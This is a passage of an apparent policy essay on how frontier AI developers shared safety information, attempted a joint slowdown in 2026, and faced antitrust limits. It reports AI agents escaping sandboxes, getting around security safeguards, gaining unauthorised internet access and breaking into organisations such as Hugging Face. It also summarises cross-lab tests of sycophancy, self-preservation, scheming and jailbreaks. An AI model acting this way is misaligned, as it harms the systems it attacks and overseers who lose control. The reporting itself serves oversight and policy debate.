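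The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols. It says they had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The evidence that the sharing works comes from the Forum, which runs it, and the update doesn't give the number of exchanges, name any company or describe an attack that a warning stopped.

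A commentator points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that outsiders can't tell how, or whether, the Forum enforces the agreement, because the full text is not public. The same commentator sees an advantage in privacy, since a company's lawyers and press office might let it send sensitive safety research to a few competitors but not publish it.

Members have more reason to share some of this information than the rest. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a company that reports one gives away little about its own progress. But a company that tells rivals its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack also reveals how far ahead it is. The update says that members have shared all three kinds of information, but its concrete examples are mostly flaws and ways to fix them.

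### Joining forces against distillation

Early in 2026, the Forum began to address adversarial distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of service), which was a commercial threat as well as a technical one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

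OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month, and Google said it had seen more attempts to extract its models' abilities. By April, the three American companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such campaigns, identify who was behind them and stop them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

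Sharing information can help AI companies detect a distiller that splits its queries among several of them so that each sees only a small share. Cybersecurity firms swap data on attackers for the same reason. But people familiar with the arrangement told Bloomberg that the AI companies were holding back because they didn't know how much antitrust guidance allowed them to share. These people didn't say what the companies had withheld. The uncertainty remained in June, when Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

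The companies give safety reasons for acting together. Meserole argues that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can then misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. The companies also have a lot of money at stake. One person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies may have both motives, and both favour cooperation here, which helps explain why three close competitors worked together.

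How much the campaigns achieved is less clear. The number of exchanges measures how hard someone tried to copy a model but not how much the copy improved, and the American companies have not shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. If it depends heavily, blocking distillation would put Chinese developers further behind and leave more time for the kind of pause that Amodei favours. If it doesn't, blocking it could mainly make Chinese developers more hostile by convincing them that their American rivals are combining against them, and the race models give no reason to think more hostility would help.

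### Testing each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when simulated users asked for help with something harmful. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

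OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, schemed, and followed higher-priority instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to expose made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

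Both reports included results that were awkward for the company publishing them, which makes those results more believable than praise for its own products would have been. The reports are still a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because each company used tests it had designed with its own models in mind.

The exchange was also limited to released models, so neither company learned what the other was training. The two companies switched off some safeguards outside the models for each other's testers, but otherwise the testers used products that any customer could buy. The reports didn't cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which had launched by the time they came out.

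OpenAI and Anthropic tried to arrange something similar in 2026, but the attempt seems to have failed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported it in September. According to a summary of that story in the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data.

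Accounts differ on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations that were still under way on 22 September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary of the reporting, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with The Information's word "neared".

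Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests two obstacles. One is that a tester could use a rival's answers for distillation. That seems a weak reason to refuse these terms, which covered only models already on sale and required each side to discard the data. However, neither side could easily check that the other had done so.

Liability is a more convincing obstacle. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI released the model anyway, a court could treat the warning as proof that OpenAI knew the risk. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". That prospect would push companies to take a rival's warning seriously, but it would also give their lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody sent one. A company that joined a voluntary scheme would also take on a legal risk that competitors outside it avoided. Ehsan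 concludes that only a rule that applied to every developer could remove this disadvantage.

### Project Glasswing and early access

A developer can also give selected outsiders access to a model it considers too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and repair security flaws in their software. The partners Anthropic named at the launch included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, but not OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Meserole describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a similar effort.

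A rival with early access to a developer's unreleased model can repair its own products before attackers get comparable tools, and can see for itself what the model can do. Rivals without access have to rely on the developer's claims. A leading developer that grants access selectively can therefore be accused of using safety as a reason to reward its partners and keep other competitors waiting.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a broader version of this charge when he argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). His argument may still be right, although Cohere competes with those companies and would gain from looser rules.

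The usual reply is that defenders need a head start. Meserole argues that the same abilities help both attackers and defenders, so one of the best protections is to give defenders access first. He is particularly worried about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, whose weak defences make them more tempting targets as attacks become cheaper to automate. Excluded rivals also benefit when a partner repairs software that everyone uses.

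This is a good argument for a staged release, but it doesn't justify any particular list of partners. It is strongest for an organisation that maintains widely used software, and much weaker for a company that mainly gains an early look at a competitor's model. Google and Microsoft fit both descriptions, so the charge is hard to settle from the partner list alone. It would be more useful to know whether a rival with equally important software could get access on the same terms.

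### How news of accidents travels

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, and the companies running them learned how slowly such news can travel. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage give these dates:

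| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish detailed reports |

The victim gave the first public warning, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents. Rivals running similar tests most needed to know how supposedly isolated agents had escaped and coordinated with each other. The detailed public explanation came 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI may have told some rivals privately before then, but there is no public record of it.

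Anthropic's disclosure came even longer after the events. On 30 July, it said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. If Anthropic had found the problem and warned other developers in the spring, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the Hugging Face revelations set off a wave of similar admissions. One company's disclosure may make it easier for others to come forward, or lead them to look for problems they had missed.

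It is hard to say how many accidents remain private. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The count is Bonta's, and no court has tested it yet. Even an accurate count wouldn't show which incidents other developers already knew about.

Existing procedures don't clearly include rivals among those who should be told about an incident. Slides by the Frontier Model Forum distinguish incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority within a set time, from incident response, in which the company and those affected contain the damage. A competitor whose systems have the same weakness is neither an authority nor a victim, so it has to rely on voluntary information sharing. The Forum's agreement could cover an escape by an AI agent as a capability of concern,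 but information in that category reveals the most about a developer's progress.

Two newer initiatives could speed up warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promise early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body that would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, according to the journalist 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They hope to start it by early 2027. Its first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and some in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to entry.

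### Evaluators who know more than the rivals do

Outside evaluators are becoming another route by which information could pass between developers. OpenAI has signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models when an assessment requires it. These evaluators will know far more about OpenAI's internal progress than Anthropic or Google does.

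Developers are trying to keep what evaluators learn from reaching their rivals. The safeguards under discussion in October included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for two companies at once, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Such a ban would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two companies' systems are failing in the same way.

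Published reports could pass on that kind of lesson, so it matters who controls them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised the evaluators editorial independence in September, but two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information without seeking approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts. Facts about a model's risk can also be trade secrets, so even redactions made in good faith may remove what a rival most needs to know.

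### What is missing

Sorting these cases by what the developers shared shows where the gaps are:

| Kind of information | Clearest public case | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and flaws | Jailbreaks and signs of distillation | Forum members |
| Test results | The 2025 cross-tests | Everyone |
| Safety methods | Guidance and datasets for dual-use prompts | Forum members |
| Internal capability | Early use of Mythos | Anthropic's chosen partners |
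| Plans | None | Nobody, as far as is known |

The second row is nearly empty after 2025, and the fourth depends on one company's decision to give outsiders access to one model. Safety methods spread more widely than the table suggests, because the Frontier Model Forum also publishes some of its work. In March 2025, for example, it released a brief on how to report tests of a model's biological risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that six companies, including xAI, agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. That could bring xAI into exchanges that the Forum's membership rules exclude it from.

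Developers don't appear to routinely tell each other how capable their unreleased models are, how much computing power they are using, or when they plan to start training or release the next model. There are good reasons not to share this information. Knowing a rival's plans can remove the incentive to outdo it, as the carmakers' exchange of tank sizes showed, and antitrust law gives companies another reason to be cautious. In the race models, knowing that a rival is close also makes a developer less careful under some conditions.

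But rivals would need some of this information for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress can undermine an agreement to pace development, and a warning about jailbreaks doesn't reveal that progress. The channels developers use most today help them deal with common enemies and flaws, but don't help them much in judging whether a rival is speeding up.

Governments may know more than rival developers do. Many developers have voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the American testing centre. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a company might brief officials on a new capability or on early results from its own tests. Companies could be more open with an agency than with a competitor, provided the agency keeps the information confidential. Meserole wants clearer rules on when an agency might have to make such information public.

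### What happens in private

Public records are a poor guide to how much rivals tell each other, because companies can cooperate for weeks before disclosing it. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed in September 2026 that his company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. He gave no details of what they had discussed, according to InfoCom.

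Information may pass between rivals without any announcement. Microsoft develops its own models, owns about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, as Ehsan notes. What Microsoft learns about either company as an investor, and whether any of it reaches the other, is not public. Researchers may also share information when they change employers or meet at conferences.

It is just as easy to overestimate how much companies share, because a channel can exist on paper and carry very little information. An announcement that six companies have agreed to share warnings doesn't show that a warning arrived in time, or that anyone acted on it. The Forum has not yet published the number of warnings its members send each year or the typical delay between discovery and delivery, though it could do so without exposing trade secrets.

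## The attempt at a joint slowdown in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both came to favour slower AI development, and each held back some of its own work. By early December, neither had announced an agreement with any rival on how fast to go.

### From a promise to an offer

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart in October, so the exception may normally apply.

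SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 4 June that Marina Favaro, Anthropic's head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy, had called for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists their conditions: well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and the agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark saw little use in pausing alone, because that would only change which developer was ahead.

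The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the offer was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The blog Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse (*Same Song, New Ticker*). A refusal is likely because the condition about several countries seems to require Chinese developers to join. A conditional offer can still be useful, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if rivals can see whether the condition is met. In June, nobody had a way to verify a pause.

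OpenAI had taken a different position the day before Anthropic's post. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that democratic governments must set the rules. An earlier appeal without commitments had achieved little. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. According to Felstead, tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no developer paused.

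In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase two months later.

### Amodei's three steps

Altman spoke first, though only to OpenAI employees. Bloomberg reported on 11 September that he had told them the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* adds that antitrust law could hinder an industry-wide agreement.

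The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

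His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access inside the company, roughly the access an employee has.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

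Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two need partners.

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the estimated American lead over China, which helps explain why he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

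### What the rivals answered

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," but he committed OpenAI only to the first step of Amodei's three-step plan. He said the company would admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he endorsed no particular policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would protect the public from misuse of the newest models, but developers could keep improving them internally, and that hidden progress can undermine an agreement.

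In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but mentions a matching commitment only from OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

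Three rival leaders endorsed pacing, but none promised to train more slowly. One made a new commitment on oversight, and even that has narrowed in practice. The commentator thezvi wrote in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but were not giving them everything that "employee-like access" had implied, partly to protect intellectual property.

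### Talks between three companies

When Lehane disclosed OpenAI's private work on safety with Anthropic and Google, he also said that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble. He didn't think the three companies needed one to work together, according to Business Today. He may be right about sharing safety research, but a joint limit on training is more likely to need one. Amodei expected some forms of coordination to need government support.

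The most concrete product of the talks is a planned standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modeled on FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Inc. Russia, also citing The Information, reports that the companies had not settled key points by October. Meta and Nvidia oppose the plan because they think it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. A body that sets minimum safety standards would not bring about a slowdown unless those standards limited training or the use of new models.

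Altman's remarks to employees in mid-October suggest how far the companies were from agreeing on a limit. He described three possible futures:

- an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that would audit the most powerful systems and monitor the use of computing power
- a merger of the leading developers into one organisation, or a common body above them, on the model of the CERN physics laboratory
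- a single developer whose self-improving AI gives it enough economic power to cut its rivals off from chips

He called the third path "terrible" and said he had included it for completeness. It resembles the decisive strategic advantage described earlier, but relies on control of a scarce input instead of force. OpenAI planned to decide within a year which path to support.

According to a third-hand account in Inc. Russia, Altman also complained that there were few proposals for limiting the speed of AI development and almost none that would work, and said that OpenAI couldn't let rivals gain ground. The position is coherent, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* pointed out that month how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

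### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Business Today reports that he called the safety concerns a "hoax" and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts in several social media posts. His opposition was a serious obstacle because Amodei's second step needs some government support and the third depends on it.

On 29 September, however, Trump signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It brought in Meta and xAI, which were outside the three-company talks, and Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry's hardware.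 Getting more companies to join seems to have required weaker terms, since internal controls and audits don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) nevertheless credits the accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US also announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a line for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting line. Agreeing to report accidents is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to slow down, but it requires much less trust, and it would give each government some experience of whether the other's reports are accurate.

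Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's plan. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but the plan does ask China to cooperate while the US tries to limit China's supply of chips. Chip restrictions give American developers more time to slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to see the slowdown as a way of keeping it behind. Offering China more chips in exchange for verified limits might make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, but it would give up much of what makes the slowdown tolerable in Washington.

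### Pauses that developers made alone

While the joint proposals stalled, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back work:

| Date | Developer | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
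| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Pretraining is the earlier and usually more expensive stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data.)

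OpenAI's two pauses followed accidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the September pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

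Anthropic's latest delay had no such trigger. Amodei says the company wanted to secure its model weights against theft and improve alignment, and that it will wait longer if the work isn't finished by January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, in addition to dozens of engineers already moved from capabilities work. Smaller research projects continue, so the pause may delay frontier progress by less than six weeks.

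Six weeks is about 15% to 35% of the estimated American lead over China, so the delay is acceptable by Amodei's standard. But it is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two he hoped for.

The developers also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 that month, and Google's Gemini Neon was out by Thanksgiving, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The release record so far can't confirm a slowdown, but it doesn't prove that the pauses were empty either, because a delay in pretraining affects models that customers would otherwise receive months later.

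Outsiders have little way to verify the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. In it, the company told investors it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

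### Two plans on one day

On 30 November, both companies proposed rules for the whole industry. Amodei outlined a federal law that would require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to independent testing and host embedded evaluators. Regulators could block unsafe models. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

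Anthropic is trying its own 14-day version of the waiting period. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", but safety, security and alignment research is exempt. If a developer produces such a model every six months and the wait adds its full length to the cycle, 14 days would slow progress by about 7%, and 60 to 90 days by 25% to 33%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and much of what makes a model more reliable could also make it more capable.

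In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The company has published its own progress on this measure, although the information is commercially sensitive.

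That disclosure is a small exception to the secrecy about internal progress described in the last section. If rivals published comparable figures, each could see roughly how fast the others were improving. But everyone would have to test on the same text, perplexity may miss gains from reinforcement learning, and the company chooses when to publish.

The two plans are compatible but limit different things. Amodei's waiting period would limit how soon a developer could use one model to build the next, whatever the model's score. OpenAI's thresholds would let a developer move as fast as it liked until it reached one. An agreement would need a common rule, and neither company has publicly adopted the other's.

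Others want to stop development rather than pace it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. On 12 November, nonprofits filed a suit seeking a halt to frontier development, separate from the subscribers' antitrust suit. A statute or court order that bound every American developer would remove each one's fear that domestic rivals would get ahead while it held back, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

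### Whether anyone slowed because a rival did

There is no public evidence that any developer slowed because another had. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay, and both of its pauses followed failures in its own systems. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and gives the September pause as an example. Amodei describes Anthropic's delay as proactive and doesn't make it depend on anyone else. Zuckerberg presented Meta's delay as the company's own decision.

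One company may have privately influenced the other. Anthropic had decided on its delay by late October, about a month after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It may have found waiting easier while its closest rival was also held up. The timing would be the same if both companies had become more worried after a summer of accidents. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know when each company made its decision and what it believed about the other at the time.

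The promise to admit evaluators did spread between rivals. Amodei describes how such practices can spread without an agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. His evidence is his own experience, and thezvi notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Feedback from recruits could plausibly spread a practice like admitting evaluators, which requires a company to give up some secrecy. It is less likely to spread a long training delay, because a company that loses its lead may also lose the recruits.

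We can therefore learn little from these pauses about whether retaliation or trust can sustain a slowdown, because no rival had made a promise that it could break. They do show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work for weeks. How much the pauses set developers back is harder to establish. OpenAI calls the September pause a "real competitive cost" but gives no figure. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

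### Fear of disaster or protection of a lead

One explanation for the companies' conduct is that their leaders are afraid. They had just seen their own models break into real organisations, and researchers inside and outside the companies were warning of worse. Both companies also held back work before there was a joint plan to promote. On this account, the joint proposals are an attempt to solve the collective-action problem that Askell and colleagues described.

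The other explanation is commercial. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead benefits from a rule that preserves the current ranking. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest listing in history according to UA.News. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't be attributed to the essay, though investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost the company much. OpenAI was also preparing to go public.

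The details of the proposals are better evidence of motive than their timing is. A rule designed only to protect incumbents should burden followers more than leaders. Anthropic's waiting period burdens leaders more, because it applies to models that advance the frontier, which developers that are catching up don't build. The planned standards body fits the commercial explanation better, since the three largest developers would write rules that smaller companies might struggle to meet. A company could also both fear an accident and want to keep its lead, and it would then propose much the same things as a company with only one of those motives, as long as everybody had to slow down equally.

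Karpf's main objection, that the industry should not set the pace, applies even if the fear is genuine. Amodei now concedes part of this, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But until Congress acts, Anthropic alone decides when its delay ends, and OpenAI alone decides whether its safeguards are good enough to resume.

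## When competition law treats coordination as collusion

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided independently to hold back work in 2026, which American antitrust law largely allows. If they had agreed with each other to hold back, a court could have ruled the agreement illegal without considering whether it made AI safer.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must also prove that two or more companies made an agreement. A company that slows down on its own therefore does not violate Section 1, even if this harms its customers.

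Courts judge agreements by one of two standards. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement without examining its purpose or effects. They reserve this rule for agreements that nearly always harm competition, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, and the defendants can then point to a benefit to competition that justifies it. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

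The choice of standard often decides the case, because companies that face the per se rule never get to justify what they did. A joint pause could easily fall under that rule because, as Felstead points out, it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts would be more likely to apply the rule of reason if developers agreed to run the same safety tests but left each company to decide what to do about the results.

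Private plaintiffs who win a competition case can recover three times their loss. In a hypothetical case where an unlawful delay cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, the subscribers would have lost $120 million and the companies would owe them $360 million.

It can be hard to tell a unilateral promise from an agreement. One example is OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious front-runner and start assisting it. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a promise only to stop competing might count as unilateral. But OpenAI could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and it said it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Carrying out the promise could therefore create the agreement that Section 1 requires.

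### Acting alike without agreeing

Rivals can also slow down together without any agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute over cut-price cigarettes, the Supreme Court described how a few large firms can keep prices high because each recognises their shared interest in doing so. The Court said this is not in itself unlawful.

That allows the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm watches the other and adjusts its own speed. If OpenAI slowed down only because it saw Anthropic slow down, there would be no agreement for a court to condemn. But the laboratory markets suggested that a group of six developers would probably have to talk to coordinate, and talking creates the legal risk.

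Conspirators rarely put their agreements in writing, so courts often infer them from the circumstances, but parallel conduct alone is not enough. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), judges have dismissed complaints that allege little more than parallel conduct, usually before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

A case about hotel prices shows what else a court may look for. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels had allegedly given the software current, non-public data, knowing that their competitors did the same, and had largely followed its recommendations, even against their independent interests. A different appeals court rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025.

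In a prisoner's dilemma, being careful alone goes against a developer's independent interests, so if several developers slow down at once, a court may suspect that they agreed to. A developer can answer that suspicion if it had a reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI had such a reason in September, when an internal model had just got around its safeguards. Anthropic would find it harder to give one if it acted on its June offer to slow down, which depended on its rivals doing the same.

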